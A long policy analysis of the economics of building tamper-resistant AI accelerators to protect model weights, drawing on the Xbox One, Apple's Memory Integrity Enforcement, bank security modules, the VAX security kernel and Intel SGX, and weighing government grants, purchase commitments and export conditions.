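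OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a newer open standard that ties model weights to approved hardware, has the same limitation. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). Even with real chips, someone would still have to decide which hardware to approve.

But the buyers who most want state-grade security, frontier labs and large cloud companies, have expert security teams, and a big enough order could get them access to confidential designs. Outside researchers also test the products and publish what they find, as they did with the cheap interposer attacks of 2025. Vendors already state in their technical documents that physical attacks are out of scope. If a vendor put them in scope, researchers would immediately try to break its protections, and buyers would have a reason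 to trust those protections if they held.

Hidden differences in security are therefore a bigger obstacle with banks and hospitals than with labs. These ordinary buyers provide much of the demand for confidential computing, and they have little reason to pay extra for a difference they can't see.

### Selling every chip

A vendor that already sells every chip it can make cannot fill extra orders, so it gains from stronger security only if buyers pay more per chip. A shortage also makes delays and chip area lost to security more costly, because buyers are waiting for every chip.

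Nvidia was in roughly this position in November 2025, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the company's quarterly results that "cloud GPUs are sold out". Revenue doubled from $57 billion in that quarter to $115.8 billion a year later. Gross margin stayed at around 75 percent, so there is no sign that Nvidia had to cut prices. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, observes that few companies have put security first during the AI boom, and that people have mostly talked about tokens, gigawatts and GPUs.

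The shortage may not last, and a vendor choosing features now has to consider the market several years ahead. There are some early signs that selling is getting harder. The investor Tunguz calculated that in the quarter ending in July 2026, Nvidia's revenue from the largest cloud companies grew 13 percent over the previous quarter, compared with 25 percent for all other customers. Nvidia's average wait for payment also rose from 45 days to 60, which Tunguz attributes to newer buyers needing financing. Martindale reports that rental prices for cloud GPUs have fallen in Asia, though that followed a US crackdown on smuggling to China and may be a regional effect.

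Nvidia is also more exposed to a fall in demand than before. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If demand fell, Nvidia would need new ways to attract customers, and stronger security could be one.

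Nvidia also bears a small part of the labs' losses through its investments in them. Tunguz puts Nvidia's shareholdings in its customers at $101 billion. But if Nvidia owned 5 percent of the lab in the example, its share of the feature's $250 million yearly value would be only $12.5 million.

### A few very large buyers

The market is concentrated enough for one buyer to matter. Fortune (2025) reported that two unnamed customers accounted for 23 and 16 percent of Nvidia's quarterly revenue in mid-2025, up from 14 and 11 percent for the top two a year earlier. These two may not have been cloud companies, because some of Nvidia's direct customers assemble servers for other companies. But hyperscale buyers, the small group of companies with the largest data centers, accounted for $60.1 billion of the latest quarter's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue, according to the filing summarized by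 secwatch.observer.

A customer that supplied 20 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue would spend about $86 billion a year. If it moved 5 percent of its orders to another vendor, Nvidia would lose about $3.2 billion in gross profit, which is more than the estimated cost of a month's delay. Avoiding that loss is a much larger incentive than the few hundred million dollars a year that labs might pay for the feature.

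A buyer's threat not to buy Nvidia's chips works only if Nvidia can't sell them to someone else, so a shortage takes away most of the buyer's power. The largest buyers also have the least need to make this threat, because they can guard their own buildings. The customers who worry most about the building's security are labs that rent space and companies that receive someone else's model, and they tend to buy through a cloud company or a server maker rather than directly from Nvidia.

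In both Confidential Bare Metal and Apple's deal with Google, the buyers got changes to software and configuration but not to the GPU. So far, no buyer is publicly known to have gotten Nvidia to change a chip to resist physical attack.

### Companies that design their own chips

When one company trains the model and designs the chip, nobody has to negotiate over the $250 million. Google loses money if someone steals Gemini's weights, and it decides what goes into the TPU. It can also inspect its own design, so it doesn't have to buy security it can't check. A feature that cost $200 million a year would be worthwhile for Google, but not for an outside vendor that collected only half of the feature's value.

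Google has partly acted on this incentive by extending its security architecture to TPUs for its consumer AI service. But a company that designs its own chips usually houses them too, so it can use guards instead of tamper-resistant circuits. It also has fewer chips than Nvidia to spread the design cost over, and it still ignores the $2.5 billion benefit to outsiders.

Selling the chips to others may change this calculation more than using them in its own data centers would for Google. Once Google puts TPUs in customers' data centers, as it plans to do with the 8tx, its guards no longer protect them. If Google wanted to run Gemini there, it would have the reason and the ability to make the chip itself more resistant to attack.

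### More valuable weights and cheaper attacks

The example fixes the loss from a theft at an invented $10 billion, but the real figure is probably rising. According to Epoch AI research cited by VentureBeat, frontier training costs have grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If the loss from a theft grew at the same rate, the feature's value to the lab would rise from $250 million a year to about $3.5 billion in three years, roughly the time it takes to develop a chip. With five such labs, the vendor could then cover even a 2 percent slowdown of every chip, as long as its own costs stayed the same.

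Training cost is an imperfect guide to that loss. If progress is fast, a stolen model may be out of date within months, which limits how long the thief can profit from it. Nvidia's sales are also growing quickly, which raises the cost of slowing every chip. Still, growth on this scale would matter even if the harm to outsiders grew just as fast, because lab demand only has to exceed the vendor's costs, not match the full public benefit, for the vendor to build the feature.

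Demand could also spread beyond the labs. Ladish said leading states can break into almost any target, but the cost forces them to be selective. RAND's figures imply total spending of up to about $1 billion a year on more than 100 SL4 operations, with budgets of up to $10 million each. If AI cut the cost of an operation tenfold, the same money would pay for 1,000, and companies that no state now bothers to attack could become targets. Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-funded attackers as well, and argues that attackers will adopt new tools faster than defenders, who must evaluate and approve them first.

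This would increase demand most for protection against software attacks. AI can search firmware for flaws or analyze a chip's power use, but someone still has to physically reach the server to attach a probe, so ordinary firms would probably ask first for audited firmware and less leakage through side channels. Vendors' response to the 2025 interposer attacks also suggests that cheap attacks alone don't change their plans.

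### One design for every customer

A vendor pays for a design once, however many customers use it. If it spends $500 million on a security feature and sells 5 million accelerators with it, the design costs $100 per chip, or 0.25 percent of a $40,000 price. One demanding buyer could therefore lead a vendor to build a feature that everyone else gets almost for free. Gordon and Loeb's model leaves this out because it doesn't cover a single investment that protects several sets of information.

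Nvidia's recent launch of Confidential Bare Metal shows how quickly such a feature can spread. Nvidia designed it with frontier labs in mind, but Sina reports that Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo will offer Nvidia's confidential computing in certified systems. Their customers include many ordinary companies that would never have asked for a lab's level of protection.

Sharing costs across customers works best for features whose main cost is design work, such as audited firmware, a mathematically proven root of trust or better protection for encryption keys. It works badly for features that make every chip slower or more expensive. A 2 percent slowdown costs $800 on each $40,000 accelerator, no matter how many the vendor sells. Most customers' preferences can then weaken security for the few who want more, as happened when Intel dropped SGX's replay protection to give cloud customers more memory.

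A vendor could avoid that conflict by making a separate chip for the labs. A design cost of $500 million, spread over 1 million accelerators, would add $500 to the price of each, which a lab with valuable weights could easily afford. The labs might say they want the secure chip and then buy a faster one. A large order placed before the design freeze would remove most of that risk, but no lab has publicly announced one.

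## Earlier cases of strong hardware security, and who paid for it

Microsoft ordered a game console processor that would resist physical attack by the console's owner, and AMD built it. Banks have bought tamper-resistant hardware for decades, and Apple has devoted chip area to making spyware harder to write. Other attempts failed. Digital Equipment Corporation canceled a very secure computer system just before it was due to go on sale, and Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors. The cases differ in who paid for the protection, who lost money when it failed, and whether a rule required anyone to buy it.

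### Xbox One, a chip built to resist its owner

Console makers often sell the machine at a loss and earn their profit on games, so a console that runs copied games costs its maker money for years. Chen (2019), a Microsoft engineer, said in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that hackers had modified every earlier console to allow piracy. In 2002, a graduate student at MIT broke the security of Microsoft's first Xbox by tapping a connection between two of its chips and reading a secret key that crossed it unencrypted. The 2025 interposer attacks on server processors also tapped a connection outside the chip.

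Microsoft aimed to make breaking an Xbox One, launched in 2013, cost the console's owner more than the price of ten games, or about $600. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's account of Chen's talk, reports this target. The designers assumed that the owner could attach anything to any pin of the processor, so they trusted nothing outside that chip, not even the console's memory. They did not try to stop someone with a chip company's laboratory.

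AMD and Microsoft designed a custom chip around that assumption:

- A separate security processor checks each stage of startup and uses fuses to prevent a return to older firmware.
- Each key is available only during the stage that needs it. Only the boot ROM, the first code to run, can read the master key.
- The chip decrypts a game, then encrypts it again under a different key before storing it in memory.
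- The system software sits on read-only partitions, so a cold start returns the console to a trusted state.

The keys also change between software versions. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, explains that breaking one version does not let the attacker decrypt or run later ones.

Microsoft paid for the protection and benefited from it. If piracy had led 2 million owners to each buy ten fewer $60 games, sales would have fallen by $1.2 billion. Microsoft would have lost $360 million of that if it kept 30 percent of the price. No law or industry standard required the protection, and Microsoft didn't need demand from console buyers, many of whom would probably have preferred a console they could hack.

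The design held up well. In 2024 hackers released Collateral Damage, an exploit that took over the virtual machine that runs the console's apps. It did not allow piracy, according to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) reports that Microsoft patched the flaw and removed the app hackers had used to get in.

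Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, completely broke the security of early Xbox One consoles in 2026, about 12 years after launch. He attacked the boot ROM by cutting the chip's voltage for an instant at two precise moments. The first cut made the chip skip the step that turns on memory protection, and the second sent it to code he had supplied. Each worked about 1 percent of the time, so both succeeded about once in 10,000 tries, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. At one try per second, an attacker who knew the timing would need about three hours on average. Finding the timing took millions of tries.

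Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because the boot ROM is part of the silicon. TechSpot points out that this mattered little to Microsoft's business by 2026, since newer consoles had largely replaced the Xbox One.

The chip was probably easier to break than the twelve years it lasted suggest. Microsoft let owners run their own software in a developer mode, which removed one of the usual reasons to attack a console, and many of its games were also available on PCs. In the talk, Chen credited Sony's PlayStation 4 with the same record, but hackers had been running copied games on some PlayStation 4 consoles since about 2018. Sony had the same financial motive as Microsoft, and its chip also came from AMD. That motive leads companies to build protection, but it doesn't guarantee that the protection works.

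### Apple's memory protection

Apple has spent heavily on defense against attackers who work for states. Its *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a feature of that name (MIE), which the company introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. MIE is mainly meant to stop mercenary spyware, which private companies sell to governments and which can cost millions of dollars per set of exploits.

Most such spyware exploits software errors that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. MIE makes these errors much harder to use:

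1. The operating system groups data in memory by its purpose, so an attacker can't easily get one kind of data treated as another.
2. For smaller pieces of data, the chip attaches a secret tag to each piece, and a program must present the matching tag to use it. If it runs past the end of its own data, it meets a different tag, and the system can stop it.
3. When the system reuses a piece of memory, it changes the tag, so old references to it stop working.
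4. Further measures keep attackers from learning or predicting the tags, including through side channels.

MIE stops software from misusing memory, but it would not detect someone changing the memory with a probe. So despite its name, it is not the memory integrity protection on the state-grade list.

The feature used resources that vendors are reluctant to give up. Apple says it dedicated more of the chip's resources to security than ever before, including processor area, processor speed and memory for the tags. Arm's original tagging scheme, which Apple and Arm later strengthened, gives each 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag, so tagging all of a phone's memory would take up about 3 percent of it. Apple's offensive security researchers worked on the design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips.

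Apple built MIE into every iPhone 17 and turned it on by default, even though spyware victims suffer most of the harm themselves and Apple says the vast majority of its customers will never be targets. Apple sells phones partly on their reputation for security, so a feature that protects a few journalists and officials can help sell the phone to everyone else. Apple can also spread the development cost over many phones. Even if MIE cost $2 billion to develop, an invented figure, that would add only $5 per phone across 400 million phones.

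It is still uncertain how well MIE works. Apple's team tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used, but could not get any of them to work around MIE, even after swapping in new software flaws. In May 2026, though, the security firm Calif announced the first public exploit to work despite MIE on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. Calif found the flaws on April 25 and had a working exploit by May 1, with help from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Calif guesses that MIE cost Apple "probably billions".

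The contrast between five years and one week makes that result look more damaging than it is. The exploit started from an ordinary user account on the Mac, whereas spyware first has to get onto a phone from outside. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) reports that Apple had fixed the flaws by July. But the exploit shows that a small team of experts with a good AI model can quickly find a way around new hardware protection.

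In November 2026 Calif also posted a video that appears to show an exploit on an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode, Apple's extra protection for people at high risk. As of November 8, Calif had published no technical details and Apple had not responded, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026). The phone's owner appears to have accepted a malicious file. If the exploit is real, it probably got past MIE too, since Apple lists MIE as a feature of its A19 phone chips, which predate the iPhone 18.

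### Payment cards and hardware security modules

Banks created a lasting market for tamper-resistant hardware, although they don't make chips and had no console-style business to protect. When a customer types a PIN at another bank's cash machine, the PIN crosses several networks and has to be decrypted and re-encrypted under each network's key. Banks do this inside hardware security modules so that their own staff never see the PIN.

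The blog Unmitigated Risk, whose author worked with these modules for years, traces them to smart cards and to the secure coprocessors that IBM made for banks in the 1980s. IBM's 4758, available from 1998, had its own processor, memory and secure startup inside a sealed enclosure. The device erased its keys if someone opened the enclosure, drilled through it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. It reached Level 4, the highest level of the federal FIPS 140 standard.

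Laws and industry rules supported this market. US law caps a cardholder's loss from credit card fraud at $50, with higher limits for debit cards if the customer is slow to report the problem, so most of the loss falls on banks and shops. The card networks require approved hardware for handling PINs, and a bank that refuses can lose access to the network. Federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information. Browser makers impose a similar rule on the signing keys of companies that issue web certificates.

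Who bears the loss from fraud affects both how much companies spend on security and how well they spend it. Ross Anderson compared American and British banks in the same 2001 work that applied the lemons argument to security. American banks usually had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was at fault. British banks could more easily blame the customer, and they grew careless. According to Anderson, they spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud, partly because their staff could dismiss complaints as lies.

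The networks later used liability to speed up the switch from magnetic stripes to chips. From October 2015, if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of an American chip card at a shop with no chip reader, the loss fell on the shop's side of the transaction instead of on the bank that issued the card. No law required shops to buy readers. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip readers fell by 76 percent between December 2015 and December 2017. Other fraud moved to online purchases, where the chip is not used.

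The hardware has held up better than the systems around it. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, also at Cambridge, extracted keys from an IBM 4758 without opening it. They used about $1,000 of extra equipment and sent IBM's banking software a series of commands, each of which it allowed on its own. This is the kind of composition attack that worries Thiergart and colleagues.

Certification did not always guarantee security, either. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson used simple tools, including a bent paper clip, to tap two certified card terminals that were common in Britain. They partly blamed the evaluation system, in which a terminal's manufacturer chose and paid the laboratory that tested it. A rule had created demand for certified terminals, and the manufacturers met that demand without building secure ones.

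Buyers also tend to stop at the level the rule requires. Hundreds of modules are certified at the federal standard's lower levels but very few at Level 4, even though IBM showed in the 1990s that a company could build and sell a Level 4 module.

### The VAX security kernel

The US government tried to create a market for much stronger security in the 1980s. In 1983 the Defense Department published criteria for rating computer systems, known as the Orange Book after its cover. The ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. To earn an A1 rating, a company had to specify its design mathematically, search for hidden channels that could leak data, and control how the product reached the customer. The government evaluated products for free and expected vendors to recover development costs through sales.

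Digital Equipment Corporation took up the offer. Its VAX computers were widely used in government and industry, and in the early 1980s it began work on an A1 system for them. The product was a hypervisor whose virtual machines could each hold data at a different level of secrecy. *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (1991), by Paul Karger, Mary Ellen Zurko and colleagues, describes how they built it. They changed the processor's microcode so that the hypervisor could fully control the virtual machines, and kept Digital's ordinary operating systems working on top of the hypervisor. The system also blurred the clocks that programs could read, to stop them from signaling secrets to one another through timing.

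The system ran well enough for the team to use it for their own development work. Customers were testing it by late 1989, but Digital canceled it in 1990 and absorbed the loss, having paid for the work. Nobody knows how well it would have resisted real attackers, because it never went on sale.

Steven Lipner, who led the project, puts much of the blame on weak demand in his history, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Customers wanted networking and other new features, but an A1 product took so long to build and evaluate that it fell behind ordinary ones. The first version did not support Ethernet, which was becoming the normal way to connect computers. Foreign sales also looked difficult, because US export rules treated systems at the highest ratings much like weapons, even though another part of the government was asking companies to build them.

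Government buyers did want secure computers, but mostly at a much lower level. A 1987 policy required agencies to have systems with C2 protection by 1992, a goal known as "C2 by '92". C2 covered features such as individual logins, access permissions and audit records, which a vendor could add to an ordinary operating system. Digital earned a C2 rating for its main operating system, VMS, and Microsoft later earned one for Windows NT, but only a handful of products reached A1.

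Agencies had little reason to choose A1. A manager who bought an A1 system would have paid more for older features and less software. If a foreign spy stole secrets from a weaker system, the harm would fall on the whole country and might not affect the manager's budget at all. The externality between a lab and the public therefore also existed within the government.

Digital's failure leaves open whether a firmer government commitment would have worked. The Defense Department had published a specification and offered free testing, but had not promised to buy a certain number of machines. Vendors took the risk that agencies would not follow the department's stated preferences, and at the top security level agencies mostly didn't.

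### SGX on consumer PCs

Intel originally designed SGX for ordinary PCs. According to Unmitigated Risk, its main uses there were protecting copyrighted content and the keys that unlock it, including for Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. In that role, SGX had to withstand attacks by the machine's owner, as the Xbox One's security did.

But Intel gave up chip area and engineering time to prevent disc copying, which lost money for film studios rather than for Intel. PC buyers got little except the ability to play the discs, which few of them did on a computer. The disc industry backed the demand for strong protection with license terms that required it for playback, but those terms covered a very small part of the PC market.

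SGX also had a poor security record. Researchers showed in 2018 that an attack called Foreshadow could read protected memory, and three more kinds of attack were published in 2019. In 2022 a team extracted protected keys from a licensed disc player. Intel had updates for many of these flaws, but some vulnerable machines still passed attestation months after the flaws became public.

Starting in 2021, Intel listed SGX as deprecated on its 11th- and 12th-generation Core processors, so owners of newer PCs could no longer play Ultra HD discs with the usual licensed software. Unmitigated Risk concludes that copy protection wasn't enough to sustain the technology. The attacks probably contributed, since each new one meant more repairs to a feature that earned Intel little. Intel kept SGX on its server processors, where cloud customers wanted it, after removing the integrity tree that had limited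 how much memory SGX could protect.

The same blog contrasts SGX with Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that has protected fingerprints and payment details on iPhones since 2013. Users never had to configure the Secure Enclave, and it protected their own data and money, whereas people who bought PCs with SGX mostly did not benefit from it.

### What separates the successes from the failures

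| Case | Who lost from a break | Who paid for protection | Rule behind the demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One | Microsoft and game publishers | Microsoft | None | About 12 years without a complete public break |
| Memory Integrity Enforcement | Spyware victims, and Apple through its reputation | Apple | None | On sale; first public bypass after eight months |
| Cards and security modules | Banks and shops | Banks and shops | Liability law, network rules and federal standards | A lasting market, with failures in software and certification |
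| VAX security kernel | Government, and the public | Digital | An A1 rating that agencies did not have to buy | Canceled before sale |
| SGX on PCs | Film studios | Intel | License terms for disc playback | Withdrawn |

Microsoft, the banks and the shops stood to lose money themselves and could decide whether to buy protection. Digital and Intel were building protection against other people's losses, so they needed others to pay them for it. This fits the earlier condition that a vendor builds a feature when the added revenue from higher sales and prices exceeds its cost.

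Apple's case is harder to explain, since it paid to prevent harm that mostly falls on a few of its users. It could do so because it sells a finished product under its own name and can use security to market that product to everyone. Nvidia has some of that incentive too. If a state stole a famous model from Nvidia's chips, journalists would name Nvidia, and customers might switch to other vendors. But unlike the individuals who make up most of Apple's customers, Nvidia's largest customers can negotiate over security and guard their hardware with two-person teams. After a theft, they would probably ask first who had given the thief physical access.

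Security rules worked when they made someone who could prevent a loss pay for it, or excluded those who didn't comply. The card networks could do both because banks and shops needed access to them. Nobody has that kind of power over how AI weights are protected. A cloud company can require security from its suppliers, but it doesn't pay when a customer's model leaks unless the contract makes it liable.

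Vendors also built the level of protection that the rules required and seldom more, as C2 and the lower certificate levels show. The same may happen with the commercial list for accelerators.

Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these are well-known ones. Companies may have abandoned other secure products before the public heard of them, which would make strong protection look more common than it is.

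### Where accelerators differ from consoles and cards

A console maker can tolerate a single expensive break. If a laboratory spends $100,000 to open one Xbox, Microsoft loses one customer's game purchases. It has a serious problem only if the method becomes cheap enough for many owners to repeat, so a target of $600 made sense. With model weights, the first successful theft gives the thief everything. A chip designed to that target would provide little protection against an attacker with up to $1 billion.

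The timing of the Xbox break would also be much more dangerous for an accelerator. A state could buy the same chip, make millions of attempts to find the right settings, and bring only the finished method to the data center. It would still need time with the target, and three hours of restarting a server would be easy to spot in a well-run building. But the attacker could have all night in a customer's server room, or in one that the state controls.

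An accelerator does have some advantages over these earlier devices. A stolen model may be out of date within a year, whereas the Xbox One had to protect games for most of a decade. An accelerator that detects tampering can also erase its copy of the weights while losing almost nothing, because the lab has other copies and can load the model again. A bank whose security module erases its keys needs secure backups and trusted staff to restore them.

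Size and speed are greater obstacles. Security modules protect small secrets, such as a 32-byte key. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up a terabyte, about 31 billion times the size of such a key. The Xbox One encrypted games in its main memory, which moved about 68 gigabytes per second. A B300's memory moves almost 120 times as much, although chip manufacturing has improved a great deal since 2013.

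Chip vendors can't simply copy the bank's solution because accelerators produce too much heat. IBM wrapped the 4758 in a tamper-detecting mesh and sealed it in resin, which traps heat. That was acceptable for a card that used a few tens of watts at most, but a top accelerator uses more than 1,000. Its enclosure would have to let cooling liquid in and out without leaving a path for a probe. Engineers could put the mesh around a whole server or rack instead, but then technicians could not replace a faulty part without triggering or disabling the mesh.

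Consoles and security modules are also closed devices that run a narrow range of approved software. Nvidia sells accelerators as general-purpose machines, and its customers want to run their own code, inspect its performance and change it often. A lab that uses an accelerator only to run a finished model needs much less freedom, so that machine could be nearly as closed as a console. RAND's proposed weight-protecting device would work in much the same way. Training and research need far more flexibility, so the comparison with consoles is weaker there.

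Accelerator vendors don't own the weights, but this difference matters less than it first appears, because AMD didn't own the Xbox games either. Microsoft stood to bear the loss, so it specified the protection and ordered the chip, and AMD earned money by building it. AMD may even have learned something it could sell again, since it announced memory encryption for server processors in 2016, three years after the console's launch. A lab that commissions its own accelerator, as OpenAI said in October 2025 it was doing with Broadcom, is in roughly Microsoft's position.

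Labs can also place large enough orders. A 2013 teardown by the research firm IHS estimated that the Xbox One's main chip cost Microsoft about $110. If Microsoft bought 50 million of them at that price, AMD received $5.5 billion over the console's life. One million accelerators at $40,000 each would cost $40 billion, more than seven times as much. But AMD had lost more than $1 billion in 2012 and badly needed the work, while demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded supply.

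## Government requirements, purchases and subsidies

A government could specify the protection it wants in accelerators and pay a vendor to build it, as Microsoft did for the Xbox One chip. It could also pay only for research, or spend very little and make security a condition of exporting chips or running a powerful model. Each option changes a different factor in the vendor's decision about whether to build the protection.

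| Tool | Term it mainly changes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants, released technology, test facilities | Design cost | Taxpayers |
| Purchase rules and purchase commitments | Extra sales and extra price | Taxpayers |
| Export conditions | Extra sales | Vendors and foreign buyers |
| Security duties on labs | Extra price | Labs and their customers |

Research might also find designs in which security slows the chip less and takes up less of its area. The other tools leave those drawbacks unchanged and try to outweigh them with revenue.

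### Public money for research and testing

Nevo, who argues that market forces alone won't secure AI systems, proposes a national "sprint" toward SL5. The White House would coordinate it over two to three years, with help from the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

On hardware, the government would start by licensing or releasing some of its own anti-tamper technology. American weapons contain parts designed to keep enemies from copying a captured missile or aircraft, so the military has experience that most chip companies lack. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would also fund new protections against physical and side-channel attacks. They would develop these to at least Technology Readiness Level 5 out of 9, where a component works in a realistic test but is not yet a product. A public agency would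 run test facilities where specialists attack AI hardware.

The first two measures would lower a vendor's design cost. The test facilities would too, and they could also let the vendor charge more, because buyers could see which chips resist attack.

Nevo gives no budget for the hardware work. If a grant covered half of the $500 million design cost assumed earlier, the vendor would save $250 million once. That is far less than the estimated $2.7 billion cost of a month's delay, even before counting the cost of slowing every chip. Grants of this size can therefore change the vendor's decision only for features that barely slow the chip or delay its release, such as audited firmware or tamper sensors in a server's housing.

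The money could also produce designs that no vendor uses. Military anti-tamper parts usually give off far less heat than an accelerator, and Nevo acknowledges that the government has withheld some of the technology as too sensitive. A design at Level 5 still needs years of work before it can go into a product, and a vendor can accept a grant without doing that work.

Nevo also wants the Defense or Energy Department to build small pilot data centers that run finished models but don't train new ones. They would serve government clients and could host a model that was found to be critical only after it was trained. Full-scale, government-owned SL5 sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. A pilot site would matter to a vendor mainly for the chips it bought. If it bought 10,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, the vendor would earn about $300 million in gross profit, which would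 not cover a $500 million design.

The pilots might not need a new accelerator. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) concludes that a purpose-built site for running trained models could reach it with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. The software stays fixed, and few people can get near the machines. RAND recommends such sites for national security work, emergencies and pilot projects, because the restrictions would rule out many ordinary uses. If RAND is right, the case for subsidizing tamper-resistant accelerators depends less on government workloads than on machines in ordinary data centers and customers' buildings.

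Britain's Digital Security by Design program, announced in 2019, offered £70 million of public funding for more secure chips, and industry was expected to contribute another £117 million. It built on CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. Software normally finds data in memory through a pointer, which is an address. CHERI doubles the length of the pointer and uses the added space to record which stretch of memory the software may reach and what it may do there. The processor blocks anything outside those limits. Like Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, this protects against faulty software but not against physical probing of the chip.

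The government reasoned that the market had failed to coordinate. Chip companies would not build CHERI into their processors while no software could use it, and software companies would not adapt their code to a chip that nobody sold. Customers were unlikely to ask for a product they had never seen. The government therefore paid for work that no company would do alone. The chip designer Arm built a prototype processor, Morello, and from 2022 companies and universities used it to adapt and test their software.

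When the program ended in 2025, a few smaller firms were developing CHERI chips for sale, but Arm had not put the design into its mainstream processors. The funding had paid for a prototype, but it did not offset the extra memory use and slower speed that CHERI would bring to every chip Arm's customers sold.

The coordination problem that Britain set out to solve is smaller for accelerators, because Nvidia writes the main software for its own chips and a handful of companies buy a large share of them. Externalities are a bigger problem, and matching funds handle them poorly. In the earlier example, a lab receives one-eleventh of the benefit from a more secure chip. An industry that gains so little has no reason to contribute the £1.67 per public pound expected under the British program, unless it wanted the feature anyway.

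### Purchase rules and purchase commitments

The US government is already preparing to use its buying power. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense law Congress passed in December 2025, orders the Defense Department to write physical and cybersecurity requirements for companies that develop, run, store or host AI for it. The strictest requirements must protect the most capable systems about as well as national security systems, the legal category for computers that handle classified, intelligence or military work. The law explicitly covers model weights but doesn't mention chips, though a duty to protect weights could extend to the chips.

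According to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the requirements will become part of defense contract rules and of the program through which contractors prove their cybersecurity. A vendor whose chip met the top-tier requirements could then win sales that a rival could not. However, the department must also weigh the downsides of slowing AI development, which gives contractors an argument against expensive hardware. A first status report to Congress was due in mid-June, before the Washington Examiner published the commentary *Binders won't stop bullets* in July.

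The main weakness of purchase rules is the government's small share of the market. In 1962 the US military and space program bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, and the average price fell from about $50 to under $3 by 1968. Federal agencies have no such influence over accelerators. Nevo cites $4.6 billion in AI-related federal contracts in the year to August 2023. The total has surely grown, but even if all $4.6 billion had gone to accelerators, it would equal only about 1 percent of Nvidia's current data-center sales. Agencies may also settle for a lower security tier, as they did under the Orange Book.

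A purchase commitment gives the vendor more certainty. The government promises to buy a certain number of chips that pass an agreed test, or to pay a surcharge on such chips when others buy them. It pays nothing if no chip passes.

The size of the order needed to repay the design depends on whether the order brings new sales. If accelerators sell for $40,000 each at a 75 percent gross margin, a vendor earns $30,000 on every additional one, so about 16,700 of them would repay a $500 million design. But if the vendor would have sold those chips to someone else, only the surcharge goes toward repaying the design. The table assumes a surcharge of $4,000, or 10 percent, which the vendor keeps in full.

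| Cost to recover | Order needed if all sales are new | Order needed if only the surcharge is new |
|---|---|---|
| Design, $500 million | 16,700 chips, $0.67 billion | 125,000 chips, $5.5 billion |
| Design and a month's delay, $3.2 billion | 107,000 chips, $4.3 billion | 800,000 chips, $35.2 billion |

During a shortage, the last column is the realistic one. A $5.5 billion order is large for a government but not for a frontier lab or a big cloud company. The government could also pay only the surcharges, which would total $500 million for 125,000 chips, and let those companies buy the chips.

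In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation used this arrangement for pneumococcal vaccines, committing $1.5 billion to top up the price manufacturers received for supplying poor countries. Manufacturers later supplied the vaccines in large numbers. The first of them were already close to market, though, so the case is better evidence that a commitment can expand production than that it can lead to a new design.

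A chip may also be outdated by the time it passes the test, which is part of what happened to Digital's VAX system. The contract could guard against this by requiring the secure chip to run within, say, 5 percent of the speed of the vendor's best ordinary chip on the delivery date. The vendor also has to believe that the government will still pay several years later, after elections and annual budgets. Setting the money aside at the start would make the promise more credible.

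A commitment also needs a precise specification. Thiergart and colleagues have drafted part of one, a standard that calls for labs to write security features into their contracts for accelerators. Labs would negotiate while the chip's architecture can still change, then test a sample before accepting a delivery, for example to confirm that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell does not meet the requirements, and it is uncertain whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The draft requires protection against physical tampering but lets each lab choose the mechanisms based on its own risk assessment, so a vendor could not tell from it how much probing a chip would have to withstand to earn the money.

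### Conditions on exports

Export rules cost the government little money, and they influence vendors by affecting sales that vendors care about. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the think tank CNAS proposed that the US Commerce Department grant export licenses more readily for chips with certain security features. For example, the department would normally approve exports to countries with a high risk of smuggling if the chips could prove their location, and deny them otherwise.

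In the location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. CNAS cites an estimate that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to develop.

The proposal was mainly meant to keep chips out of China, not to protect model weights. But CNAS noted that both purposes need chips that resist attacks by an owner with physical access, and that commercial products at the time did not. If a license depended on that resistance, a vendor would gain whole markets by building it in. By the earlier estimate, selling 50,000 additional accelerators a year would bring in $1.5 billion in gross profit, three times the assumed design cost.

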